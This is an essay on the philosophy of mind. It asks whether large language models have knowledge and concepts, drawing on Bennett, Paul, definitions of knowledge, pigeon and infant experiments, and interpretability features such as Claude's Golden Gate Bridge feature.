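Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a more exact test. He asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. He answers that explaining by beliefs sometimes reveals a pattern that a chemical explanation would leave out. Under what he calls the unity condition, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

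A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and saying that the creature believes there is food nearby would add nothing. Another animal might dig when it hears something underground, climb when it sees a nest, and wait when it smells a burrow. These sounds, sights and smells share only the fact that they occur where the animal could get food, and the movements share only the fact that they are likely to get it. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, so we are entitled to say that the animal thinks its actions will get it food. Bennett allows for mistakes by including situations that merely resemble those in which food is available.

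McCarthy's thermostat fails this test because it has only one kind of input and two output settings. The speaking thermometer also fails, and so does the apple bud, even though the amounts of cold and warmth it needs to open can vary. Bennett thinks this explains why people feel it is simply wrong to talk about a thermostat's beliefs. He stresses that the test concerns only how complex the behaviour is and in what way, not whether it comes from an animal or a machine.

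A large language model does much better. A user may ask it for the capital of France in Finnish, ask it to correct an essay that puts the French government in Lyon, or ask which city to fly to for a meeting at the French parliament. These requests may not share a single word, but the fact that Paris is the capital bears on the answer to each, and a good model responds suitably to all of them.

By Bennett's test, the model's behaviour supports saying that it has the information about Paris. The colleague with the chatbot would object that it's simpler to say the program puts likely words together. But that is true of everything the program writes, including its mistakes, so it doesn't pick out the cases in which the fact about Paris matters. Similarly, "her nerve cells fired" is true of everything a woman does and doesn't explain why she booked a flight to Paris. A small chatbot that could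 answer only one form of the question would be closer to the thermometer.

### Instrumental knowledge

A philosopher can hold that language models know something without holding that they know it as people do. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul credit these models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities and contrast with the "worldly" knowledge of human agents. L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, developed the idea in 2026, describing instrumental knowledge as the ability to use an instrument reliably and successfully for a defined task.

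To have instrumental knowledge, something needs a task with a standard of success, an instrument that serves the task, and a record of success that isn't due to luck. When a language model summarises a report, the task is the summary and the instrument is the model's trained capacity to predict text. If its summaries are reliably good, it has instrumental knowledge of how to summarise, but it doesn't necessarily know anything about the events in the report.

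Paul accepts that worms and language models have such knowledge, but not that plants, thermostats or the sphex wasp do. A thermostat reliably uses a switch to keep a room warm, but it lacks the flexibility Paul requires. The sphex is a standard example of an animal that looks clever but isn't flexible. It catches a cricket for its young, leaves it at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to look round, and then comes out to drag the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres while the wasp is in the burrow, it brings the cricket back to the entrance and goes in to look round again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and the wasp inspected the burrow again each time.

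But Fabre also tried this on wasps from another colony, and after two or three moves they took the cricket straight in. If flexibility is what matters, those wasps should be classed with the worms. One could reply that the wasps showed little flexibility, but worms don't have much either. A roundworm with about 300 nerve cells can learn to turn away from the smell of bacteria that have made it ill.

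Thermostats are a harder case, because some now on sale record when people turn the heating up and down, and after a week or so set their own schedule. Like the worm, they change what they do because of what has happened to them. A language model usually doesn't change in this way while people are using it, since its developers fix its internal settings when training ends. It is flexible in a different way, in that it can respond to an enormous variety of requests and take account of anything the user has told it earlier in the conversation.

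"Flexible" could mean that something learns from experience or that it has many suitable responses available. Under the first meaning, the self-adjusting thermostat qualifies, but a model with fixed settings is hard to include. Under the second, the model easily qualifies, but the worm is doubtful. Either way, it is hard to separate worms and language models from all thermostats and wasps. Bennett's unity condition excludes thermostats more clearly, because even the self-adjusting kind responds only to a few readings and the turning of a dial. But it may also exclude the worm, if a short list of smells and turns covers everything the worm does.

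Paul could keep her verdicts by treating flexibility as a matter of degree and ranking the wasp just below the worm. Her account would then lack a sharp boundary, which isn't a serious problem, but it would also imply that a good enough thermostat knows something.

### Language and a model of the world

Paul's argument assumes that language models lack full linguistic competence and have no world model. A world model is an internal representation of how things are arranged and affect each other, which its owner can use to work out what would happen if something changed. A commuter uses one when she hears that a bridge is closed and predicts which roads will be jammed.

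Language models have had trouble counting the *r*s in "strawberry", which seems to support the claim about language. But Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deflating Deflationism* that the program first cuts text into chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limitation of eyesight, since a man who can't read a sign without his glasses may still have a perfect command of English.

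This argument relies on a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone is capable of, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Tiredness or distraction can make a competent speaker say something ungrammatical. The distinction makes it harder to prove that a model lacks competence, but also harder to test the claim that it has competence, because any failure could be put down to performance. The explanation about chunks is convincing because it correctly predicts which tasks will go wrong.

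By late 2026 the premise about language was hard to defend in any general form. Language models write long, well-organised prose in many languages, and the Claude model that found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November wrote it in a formal language where one wrong symbol can invalidate a step. If the models lack something, it is probably a connection between words and things, such as having tasted a strawberry. Looking for that connection is reasonable, but most people would call it experience rather than linguistic competence.

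Programmers now routinely let language models change a piece of software, run it, read the error messages and try again. To do this well, a model has to anticipate how a change in one file will affect the others. This is evidence that it has a world model of the software, in that it represents how the parts depend on each other. It is much weaker evidence that the model represents how kitchens or weather work, and a model can describe a program correctly and still be very bad at predicting where a dropped cup will roll. The premise may be true of some subjects and false of others. Where it is false, Paul's contrast suggests that a model's knowledge is closer to the worldly kind than she allows.

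### The map and the abacus

The strongest objection is that language models don't have even instrumental knowledge. In their reply to Yildirim and Paul's original proposal, Goddu and colleagues write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People have the knowledge and use these tools to find their way or add up their debts. Goddu and colleagues see a language model as a tool too. People built it to look like a speaker, but modeling a speaker well doesn't make it one, and it performs people's tasks without having any of its own.

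They also object to the term "instrumental", which psychologists use for what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions, as when a rat finds out that pressing a lever brings food. They argue that predicting the next word is nothing like this. Suppose someone sees a light on a wall turn green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red. She can predict that green will come next, but she may have no idea that a traffic light outside the window is producing the colours, or that they would stop if somebody switched it off. In their view, no amount of prediction could teach her what it is to *make* something happen. Children learn that by acting and by watching others act.

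The example shows that good prediction is possible without causal understanding. It doesn't rule out a predictor acquiring such understanding, because someone who had to predict the colours during power cuts, roadworks and changes of timing might do best by working out that there was a traffic light. More importantly, these models no longer learn only by prediction. Developers also train them by trial and error. A model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and the training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. This is more like the rat learning to use its lever than someone learning to predict the lights on the wall.

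Goddu and colleagues could reply that the rat wants the food, whereas the model wants nothing. Their deepest objection, and the hardest to assess, is that only living, social beings with needs can know things. A hired driver knows the way to an address she has no wish to visit, so doing someone else's task doesn't prevent knowledge. She does have wishes of her own, such as getting paid, but it isn't obvious why these should affect whether she knows the way. The comparison with a map is weaker still, because a map does nothing until somebody reads it, while a language model booking a trip can notice that a train is cancelled and look for another.

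Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, use "deflationist" for someone who rejects every attribution of mental states to language models and "inflationist" for someone who accepts at least some. They examine two ways of arguing for deflationism.

One way to argue that a language model doesn't know something is to show that its success doesn't carry over to similar tasks. If a pupil does well in arithmetic tests set by her own tutor and no better than chance in everyone else's, she has probably memorised the answers. This reasoning is good but needs care, because people also fail in odd ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, some people say two, even though they know it was Noah. Smaller and earlier language models often gave the same answer.

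The other way is to explain where the model's behaviour comes from, and so make the mental explanation unnecessary. The colleague does this by saying that the chatbot only puts likely words together. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such arguments tend to assume what they are meant to prove, that something with this origin can't also have beliefs. Explaining how the chatbot came to behave as it does doesn't show that it only puts likely words together, just as explaining jays' good memories by natural selection doesn't show that jays only reproduce.

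They defend a modest inflationism, on which people's habit of talking about a model's knowledge, beliefs and desires gives us some reason to accept that it has them, unless we find evidence against it. They recommend far more caution about attributing consciousness, which is more demanding. Goddu and colleagues would not accept that knowledge is undemanding, since it demands a great deal if it requires being a living agent. The two sides therefore disagree about what knowledge is.

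### Five definitions and a platypus

Computer scientists have often avoided the problem by choosing a simple test. They commonly say that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ...". But a model may fill in "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) therefore restates five definitions from philosophy so that researchers can test a model against them.

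They begin with belief. M believes p if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives, such as "Berlin" compared with "Hamburg". They also define a stricter kind, belief⁺:

M believes⁺ p if and only if

1. M believes p;
2. for every q, if p implies q, then M believes q;
3. there is no q such that M believes q and q implies not-p.

In the table, Bp means that M believes p, B⁺p that it believes⁺ p, and ∧ means "and".

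| Definition | M knows p if and only if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (tb-knowledge) | p ∧ B⁺p | p is true, and M believes it along with everything that follows from it |
| Justified true belief (j-knowledge) | p ∧ Bp ∧ Jp | p is true, M believes it, and there is a rationale for it, such as a correct chain of reasoning |
| Basic knowledge (g-knowledge) | p ∈ K | p is in M's store of knowledge, K |
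| Virtuous belief (v-knowledge) | p ∧ Bp ∧ Vp | p is true, M believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief |
| Predictive knowledge (p-knowledge) | probably (p ∧ B⁺p), and probably (q ∧ B⁺q) for relevant q | M is usually right about p and about the relevant things that follow from it |

For predictive knowledge, they suggest a threshold. If q follows from p, the probability that M believes q should be above, say, 0.95:

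P(Bq | p → q) > 0.95

The definition based on a store of knowledge is the least useful, and Fierro and colleagues advise against using it. Nobody has found a part of a language model that contains all and only what it knows. If we count everything the model writes as part of the store, then a chatbot that names Lyon as the capital of France knows that Lyon is the capital, and "know" is no longer factive. The condition about truthfulness is attractive but hard to check, because a model that aims at the truth may give the same answers as one that aims to please a user who wants the truth.

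They tried some of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the sentence "Platypuses are mammals". The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, as one would expect of a mammal. It then answered no when asked whether mammals lay eggs, but yes when asked whether platypuses do.

If no mammals lay eggs and platypuses do, then platypuses aren't mammals. The model believes something that implies that p is false, which breaks the third condition for belief⁺. So by the true-belief definition, it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

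By the justified-belief definition, the language model knows that platypuses are mammals. When Fierro and colleagues asked it to explain step by step, it answered that mammals are warm-blooded, have hair or fur and feed their young on milk, and that platypuses have all these traits, although they are unusual in laying eggs. This reasoning is correct and supports the conclusion. According to Fierro and colleagues, the model also has predictive knowledge of the fact, because most of what it infers about platypuses and other mammals is right.

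The negative verdict is a little harsh. Many zoologists would say "no" if a child asked whether mammals lay eggs, meaning that mammals in general don't. The model's longer explanation describes monotremes, such as platypuses, as mammals that lay eggs. This contradicts its short answer only if that answer meant that no mammals lay eggs. This doesn't settle whether the model has the concept of a mammal.

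The second condition for belief⁺ is even harder to meet, since no one believes everything that follows from what they believe. Someone who accepts the basic principles of arithmetic would have to accept every theorem they imply, including those nobody has proved yet. Taken literally, the true-belief definition implies that people know almost nothing. The predictive definition avoids this because it covers only relevant consequences and allows some failures. It is also the closest of the five to how computer scientists test models in practice.

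### Whether Claude knows the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

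If Claude has high confidence in what it has proved, then by the justified-belief definition it knows that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is in fact true, which is the main requirement for knowing it. Claude's justification is also nearly as strong as it could be, because a proof rules out every way of being wrong except a fault in the checking, and several independent checks make such a fault very unlikely.

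The predictive definition requires more, but we can test whether a system meets it. Mathematicians have spent decades proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". Anyone who knows that the hypothesis is true should now be ready to treat those consequences as proved. A system that could recite the theorem but still treated them as unproved would know the theorem only slightly.

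Such a test would soon show that "Claude" is ambiguous. A language model's training ends at some date, and it doesn't automatically remember other people's conversations. Someone who opened a new conversation with the same model, without giving it the proof or letting it search the web, might well be told that the hypothesis is an open problem. The system working with Alpöge had the proof available and could use it, but the stored program that answers everybody may never have had it. If anything knew the theorem in November, it was that system with its files, just as an author may know what is in her book only with the manuscript in front of her.

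Goddu and colleagues would say that Alpöge knows the theorem and that Claude is the abacus. They would have to rely on the claim that Claude is a tool and not an agent, because their argument about traffic lights doesn't apply here. Nothing causes the primes to be distributed as they are, and nobody could intervene to change their distribution. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as adding that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", whereas an abacus never gets ahead of its user.

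They could accept this and say that nobody knew the theorem until Alpöge saw that the proof was complete, just as nobody knows what is in a photograph a telescope took overnight until an astronomer looks at it. This view is consistent, but it implies that Alpöge then knew mainly that a proof existed and had passed the checks. No one can read 17 million lines, so the reasons that make the theorem certain would be in no one's mind.

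Lean is more like the abacus than Claude is. It checks each step without error and will accept any valid proof, about primes or anything else, but it doesn't look for proofs or use the results. On Sosa's account, a belief is animal knowledge if it is true because of the believer's competence. Claude's competence does explain why it arrived at a correct proof, though some of the credit goes to Alpöge. Whether Claude has a belief is still open, but merely storing something as true, a thin kind of belief, seems to be enough for knowledge, and a system that has just written the proof probably meets that condition.

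### How people talk about chatbots

Journalists seldom write that a chatbot knows things. In a corpus of more than 20 billion words of news, "knows" was the mental verb that occurred most often with "ChatGPT", but it did so only 32 times. The count doesn't show how many of those writers meant it literally, or how many would deny that ChatGPT knows anything. It also covers only edited prose, so it leaves out casual conversation, such as two colleagues talking while they try out a chatbot on a phone.

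Specialists are divided. Fierro and colleagues put the question to 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists.

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided, found the question unclear or gave another answer. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know. About half of the computer scientists agreed that knowledge is true belief, while about half of the philosophers disagreed, so some of the dispute about language models is about what the word "knowledge" means. These answers are from 2024 and concern much weaker models, so the figures for "now" are out of date.

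Ordinary people's views of language models can shift quickly. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 489 American adults without special knowledge of AI to four groups. They later excluded 19 for rushing through the survey or failing an attention check, leaving 470. Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes, and the fourth watched nothing. Each video matched one of Dennett's stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Everyone then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

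People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos changed how people felt about language models and how much they trusted them, but not which mental capacities they thought the models had. Perhaps most participants already thought of the models as machines or tools, so they learned nothing new from these videos. Nine months later, a follow-up with 604 people produced the same pattern. In the follow-up, those who had seen the machine video were also less likely to rely on a model's answer when it was logically inconsistent.

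This is awkward for Grzankowski and colleagues, who treat people's ordinary attributions as some evidence that language models have mental states. Changing someone's mind with a video isn't suspicious in itself, since a film about platypuses could change what people say about mammals. But Chen and colleagues' videos gave the same information about how language models learn, apart from the section that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. The ratings rose mostly because the narrator described the same thing differently.

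## What it takes to have a concept

The small language model that called platypuses mammals also denied that mammals lay eggs. One reader may say the model has the concept of a mammal but is confused about eggs, while another may say it has only learned which words tend to occur near "mammal". To settle this, they would have to agree on what it takes to have a concept, but people's use of "concept" varies as much as their use of "know".

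Suppose a graduate student trains pigeons to peck at photographs of people. The birds get it right even with photographs they have never seen, so she tells a visitor that pigeons have the concept of a person. Later, her brother asks whether a pigeon has any concept of what a person is. Her view of the birds hasn't changed, but she says of course not, because a pigeon has no idea that people have names or jobs.

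Researchers use the word "concept" in different ways. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who study animals often ask only whether an animal's responses extend to a whole category of things. Psychologists and philosophers usually require something that can play a part in thinking. For example, English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l", but they don't have to be able to think about "r" to hear it. On the stricter use, being able to sort sounds into two kinds isn't enough to have a concept of either.

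Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main options: a representation in the mind, an abstract meaning, or an ability, such as telling cats from other things and drawing conclusions about them. Whichever is right, we still need a way to find out whether a particular creature has a concept.

### Four criteria

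Four criteria are common in this debate. For the concept of an X, they run roughly from weak to strong:

- **Sorting:** it responds differently to Xs and to other things, including examples it has never met before.
- **Noticing errors:** it can detect some of its own sorting mistakes.
- **Inference:** once it has classed something as an X, it draws conclusions that go beyond what it perceives.
- **Free combination:** it can combine its concept of an X with its other concepts to form new thoughts.

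A seven-year-old can meet all four conditions for having the concept of a skunk. She recognises one in a new picture book. If she calls a black-and-white cat a skunk, she may look again and correct herself. She expects a skunk to smell even when it is behind glass, and she can wonder whether a skunk could be a head teacher. Children also say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk if it comes to look and behave like a cat, so their concept isn't based only on looks.

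In 1982, the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a version of the free-combination criterion called the generality constraint. As *Invertebrate Minds* explains it, a creature with concepts of two individuals, a and b, and two properties, F and G, must be able to think that a is F, that a is G, that b is F and that b is G. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is tired can also think that Anna is tired and that Ben is tall.

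The constraint rests on the idea that concepts are reusable parts of thoughts. With concepts of ten individuals and twenty properties, a creature can think 10 × 20 = 200 simple thoughts. A creature that had instead learned 200 separate responses might do just as well on familiar cases. But it would need ten more lessons to apply a new property to all ten individuals, whereas the creature with concepts would only need to learn the property.

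Taken strictly, the generality constraint seems to require being able to think that the number seven is tired. *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker version instead. The choice of version affects whether simple animals count as having concepts. *Do honeybees have concepts?* (2011) denies that bees have them, partly because bees don't satisfy the constraint. In response to this kind of objection, Carruthers's *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2012) argues that some versions of the constraint are poorly motivated and that the others support the view that invertebrates have concepts. A weaker version is reasonable, since even people can't make sense of every combination of their own concepts. But the fewer combinations we require, the less the criterion separates a thinker from an animal with a handful of fixed routines.

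### Pigeons and photographs of people

The American psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published the best-known experiment on animal concepts in 1964. They trained pigeons with more than 1,200 colour slides of cities, countryside, water and other scenes. In each session, about half of the slides showed at least one person. The people were near or far, alone or in groups, clothed or naked, and often partly hidden by trees or cars. Pecking a key sometimes brought the pigeon grain if the slide showed a person, but never if it didn't.

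The pigeons learned the task quickly, and Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) stress that they also responded correctly to pictures they were seeing for the first time. This matters because a pigeon could memorize a set of old pictures. Aust and Huber (2001), in *The role of item- and category-specific information in the discrimination of people*, distinguish what a bird learns about individual pictures from what it learns about the category, and only the second can help with a picture it has never seen. Other researchers have replicated the 1976 result, and pigeons have since learned to pick out trees, cars, chairs, flowers, cats and dogs.

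Herrnstein and Loveland first suggested that the pigeons learned so easily because they already had a concept of people and applied it to the slides. Dittrich and Adam (2010) doubt we can assume this, because birds may not see photographs as we do. The visual systems of birds and mammals have evolved separately since their last common ancestor, which lived about 310 million years ago. A pigeon may see a photograph of a man in a park as an arrangement of coloured patches.

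A pigeon could sort the slides by such patches without recognising anybody. It might peck, for instance, whenever a slide has enough skin colour and something upright in it. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) conclude that pigeons probably handle complicated picture categories this way, by reducing them to a few visual features or dimensions.

This explanation fits an experiment in which pigeons saw 80 pictures of a dot and a closed curve. After 49 sessions, they still hadn't learned to sort the pictures by whether the dot was inside the curve. No patch of colour or texture distinguishes the two kinds of picture, although to us being inside something is a much simpler idea than being a person. When the experimenters coloured the inside of each curve bright red, the birds learned the task. The experimenters then darkened the red step by step until it matched the background, and the birds could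 still sort new curves to a limited extent.

Researchers on animal minds often prefer the explanation that credits the animal with the least sophisticated process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* reports the good objection that natural selection doesn't aim at simple solutions, so a simpler explanation need not be more likely to be true. But besides being simple, the explanation by visual features accounts for what pigeons find easy and what they find hard.

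Even if it is correct, the pigeons still meet the sorting criterion. People also recognise each other by visual features, but we differ from pigeons in what we do after that. The student was applying the inference criterion when she told her brother that pigeons have no idea of names or jobs. Pigeons in a town square gather round a man who opens a paper bag, so they may well expect food from people. But a bird that pecks a key when it sees a photograph of a man may expect grain from the machine and nothing from the man.

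### Catching one's own mistakes

The philosopher Colin Allen wanted a test that goes beyond sorting but doesn't require language. Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, argues that it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it:

1. systematically tells some Xs from some other things;
2. can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so;
3. can learn to tell them apart better because it detects these mistakes.

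Allen's reason is that an animal can't notice a mistake without something to compare its present impression with. The impression can't be the standard, because it misled the animal. The animal must therefore have some representation of Xs that doesn't depend on what it is currently perceiving, and Allen thinks we can reasonably call this a concept.

Allen offers the conditions as evidence that something has a concept, not as a definition of having one. A victim's blood on a man's socks is good evidence that he is a murderer, but it isn't what makes him one. The comparison is not quite fair, because people already agree on what a murder is, whereas researchers who accept Allen's evidence are also deciding what to count as a concept.

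Herrnstein and Loveland's experiment doesn't show that pigeons meet the condition about detecting mistakes. A pigeon that pecks at a slide of an empty street gets no grain, so it can learn that pecking brought no grain without noticing that the street is empty. To test for self-correction, experimenters could show a slide briefly, let the bird choose, then show the slide again and let it change its choice before any food arrives. A changed choice might only be a new response to a longer look. But it would be hard to deny that the bird had learned from its own mistake if it then did better on similar slides, still without food to guide it.

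An apple bud can't do this, but a dog such as Stich's Fido might. If he bites a plastic bone, drops it, and next time sniffs before biting, he meets all three conditions. That would be good evidence that he has some concept, but not that it is our concept of a bone.

### A screen that swings through a box

Psychologists have studied a more basic concept in young infants, that of an object that continues to exist when out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants lack this concept until they are about nine months old. Before then, they don't lift a cloth to get a toy underneath it, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. But a baby might know that the toy is there and not yet be able to do one thing in order to do another.

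Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore devised a test in which infants only had to look. The 21 infants in the main experiment were on average five months and 12 days old. Each sat on a parent's lap and watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the infant's interest dropped. The experimenters then placed a yellow box with red stars behind the screen and showed two events:

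- In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped after 120 degrees when it touched the box, and came back.
- In the impossible event, the screen seemed to swing right through the box to 180 degrees. When it came back, the box was standing there intact. The experimenters did this by changing the lighting around a one-way mirror, so that the infant saw the reflection of an identical screen with no box behind it.

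Infants who had watched a screen swing through 180 degrees many times looked longer when it did so again, apparently through a hidden box, than when it stopped at the box after 120 degrees. If the box no longer existed for them, the 120-degree swing should have interested them more, because it was new. A control experiment, with the box to one side of the screen's path, tested whether the infants just liked big swings. Its results supported Baillargeon and colleagues' conclusion that five-month-olds understand that a hidden object still exists and that one solid object can't pass through another. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, found the same effect in 4 1/2-month-olds, and in those 3 1/2-month-olds who had quickly lost interest in the screen.

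The American psychologist Marshall Haith thought that researchers were reading far too much into looking times. In a debate with Elizabeth Spelke in April 1997, published as *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition* (Haith, 1998), he asked how much of the cognition is "in the head of the infant" and how much is in the theorist's mind, and he called the usual interpretation of infants' behaviour "much too rich". The psychologist observes that an infant looks at something for a certain number of seconds, and infers that the infant was surprised because it expected the screen to stop.

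Haith had also suggested that a short-lived afterimage might explain some of the results. An infant with a fading trace of the box might look longer because the screen swings into the trace, without any idea that the box is still there. The experiment's timing doesn't rule this out. The screen moved at about 30 degrees per second and hid the box after one second, so it reached the box's position only about three seconds later.

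Spelke (1998) answered that psychologists have developed good tools for investigating human thought and have adapted some of them for children who can't yet speak. This is a fair reply to anyone who distrusts looking times in general, since adults' reaction times also need interpretation. But it doesn't show that the interpretation of the screen experiment is right.

### Surprise or familiarity

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, worked out a rival explanation in detail. Infants often prefer new things, but they sometimes prefer familiar ones, especially when they haven't finished taking them in. In slightly simplified notation, their model is:

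looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

L is the infant's general level of looking. S is the effect of a change in the screen's movement since the familiar event, and B is the effect of the box appearing or disappearing. P is the effect of seeing something impossible. We add each effect if the change or impossibility is present and subtract it if not. S is positive if the infant prefers a new movement and negative if the infant prefers the familiar one.

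For infants who are used to the 180-degree swing without a box, the model gives:

- impossible event: L − S + B + P
- possible event: L + S + B − P
- difference: 2P − 2S

Baillargeon and colleagues found that the difference was positive. It would be positive if the infants were surprised by the impossible event (P is above zero), or if they weren't surprised and just preferred the familiar swing (P is zero and S is negative). We can't tell which explanation is right from these two events alone.

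Bogartz and colleagues therefore ran a fuller experiment with 36 infants. A third first got used to the 180-degree swing without a box, a third to the possible event and a third to the impossible one. All then saw these three events and a 120-degree swing without a box. Novelty and familiarity, not impossibility, explained how long they looked. In a further experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the first event three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who had seen it seven times.

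The original control experiment is some evidence against this explanation. With the box out of the way, nothing impossible happens, so the difference between the long swing and the short one should be −2S. Infants who preferred the familiar swing should have looked longer at it in the control too, and apparently they didn't. But a preference for the familiar depends on how much the infant has already seen, so it may vary between small groups.

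*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. The infants tended to look longer both at unexpected events and at visually new ones. The two effects were small, about equal in size, and varied independently of each other. A preference for novelty or familiarity is therefore unlikely to explain all such results, although it may still explain those of the screen experiment.

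If Baillargeon and colleagues are right, a five-month-old does something close to inference. It puts together two facts, that there is a box it can't see and that objects are solid, and so expects the screen to stop. Its longer look when the screen doesn't stop might also be a sign that it has noticed a mistake, but the experiment doesn't test whether the infant learns from the mistake or can combine ideas freely. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accepts that infants make assumptions about objects when they track them, but says it isn't clear that these early representations are concepts. An infant might use them only to follow objects with its eyes, much as a listener uses the difference between "r" and "l" only to hear words.

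### Directions and hidden variables

Researchers can't open up a baby and read off its concepts, but they can inspect every number inside a language model. At each stage of processing, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Llama-3-8B, for example, uses lists of 4,096. Many researchers say that a model has a concept if there is a *direction* in the space of these lists that matches it. A direction is a fixed set of weights for adding up the numbers:

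activation = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

The x's change with the text, while the weights, the w's, stay the same. If the total is high for texts about ambition and low for other texts, the weights define a direction for ambition. Researchers also call such directions features.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of this kind, called linear probes, for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For ambition, they used 11,854 short texts in matched pairs. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The probes did well on texts not used in training, even with fewer than 80 weights.

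This shows that the model's numbers carry information about ambition, but not that the model uses that information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, although the hand does not use the information.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, define concepts differently. For them, a concept is a hidden variable in a statistical model of how text comes about. Tense is an example, with values such as past and present. If x is the text so far, y is the next chunk of text and z is a complete setting of the hidden variables, then:

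p(x, y) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z), summed over all settings z

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the numbers inside a language model are approximately a weighted mixture of logarithms of probabilities. Each probability is the chance, given the text, that a concept has a particular value, such as "past" for tense. One of the conditions is that the text leaves almost no doubt about the values. "Yesterday she walked home" meets this condition for tense, but many sentences are less clear about other concepts, such as the writer's mood.

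If the conditions hold, the theorem helps explain why simple probes work so well. But a concept in this sense belongs to the process that produced the text, and the language model only estimates its value. Tense would be such a concept even if nobody had built a language model. So when someone says that a model "contains" the concept of tense, they may mean only that the model is good at inferring which tense a writer used.

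### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had found millions of features in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that this feature resembles a human concept in several respects.

One feature, or pattern of internal activity, in the language model Claude responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in different languages and in pictures. It may respond weakly to similar bridges but reaches its highest values only for this one. It also affects what the model does. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

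Beckmann and Queloz add that the feature can be right or wrong. Training strengthened it because it helped the model predict text about the bridge, so its function is to represent the bridge, and responding to anything else is an error. This resembles Dretske's account of false beliefs, which fits the feature better than it fits an apple bud, because the feature responds to French prose and to photographs that have little in common except the bridge.

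The evidence about the feature's effects is weaker than it looks. Forcing the feature to ten times its maximum shows that it can change the model's answers, but not that it produces them at its usual strength. Similarly, a tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but that isn't how people walk. The evidence would be stronger if switching the feature off made the model's answers about the bridge worse without changing its answers about other landmarks.

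*From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) argues that the features of a language model "fall far short of human concepts". Human concepts are stable across occasions and people, form hierarchies, and combine by systematic rules. Nothing in the design of a language model requires its features to have these properties. When researchers repeat the training with a different random starting point, only some of the features reappear.

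The usual way to find features in a language model is to train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the numbers inside the model. Two such networks can produce different lists of features for the same model. This instability is a problem, but it may be due more to the method than to the model. Similarly, if two botanists divided a meadow into different plant communities, we might doubt their categories without concluding that the meadow had no structure.

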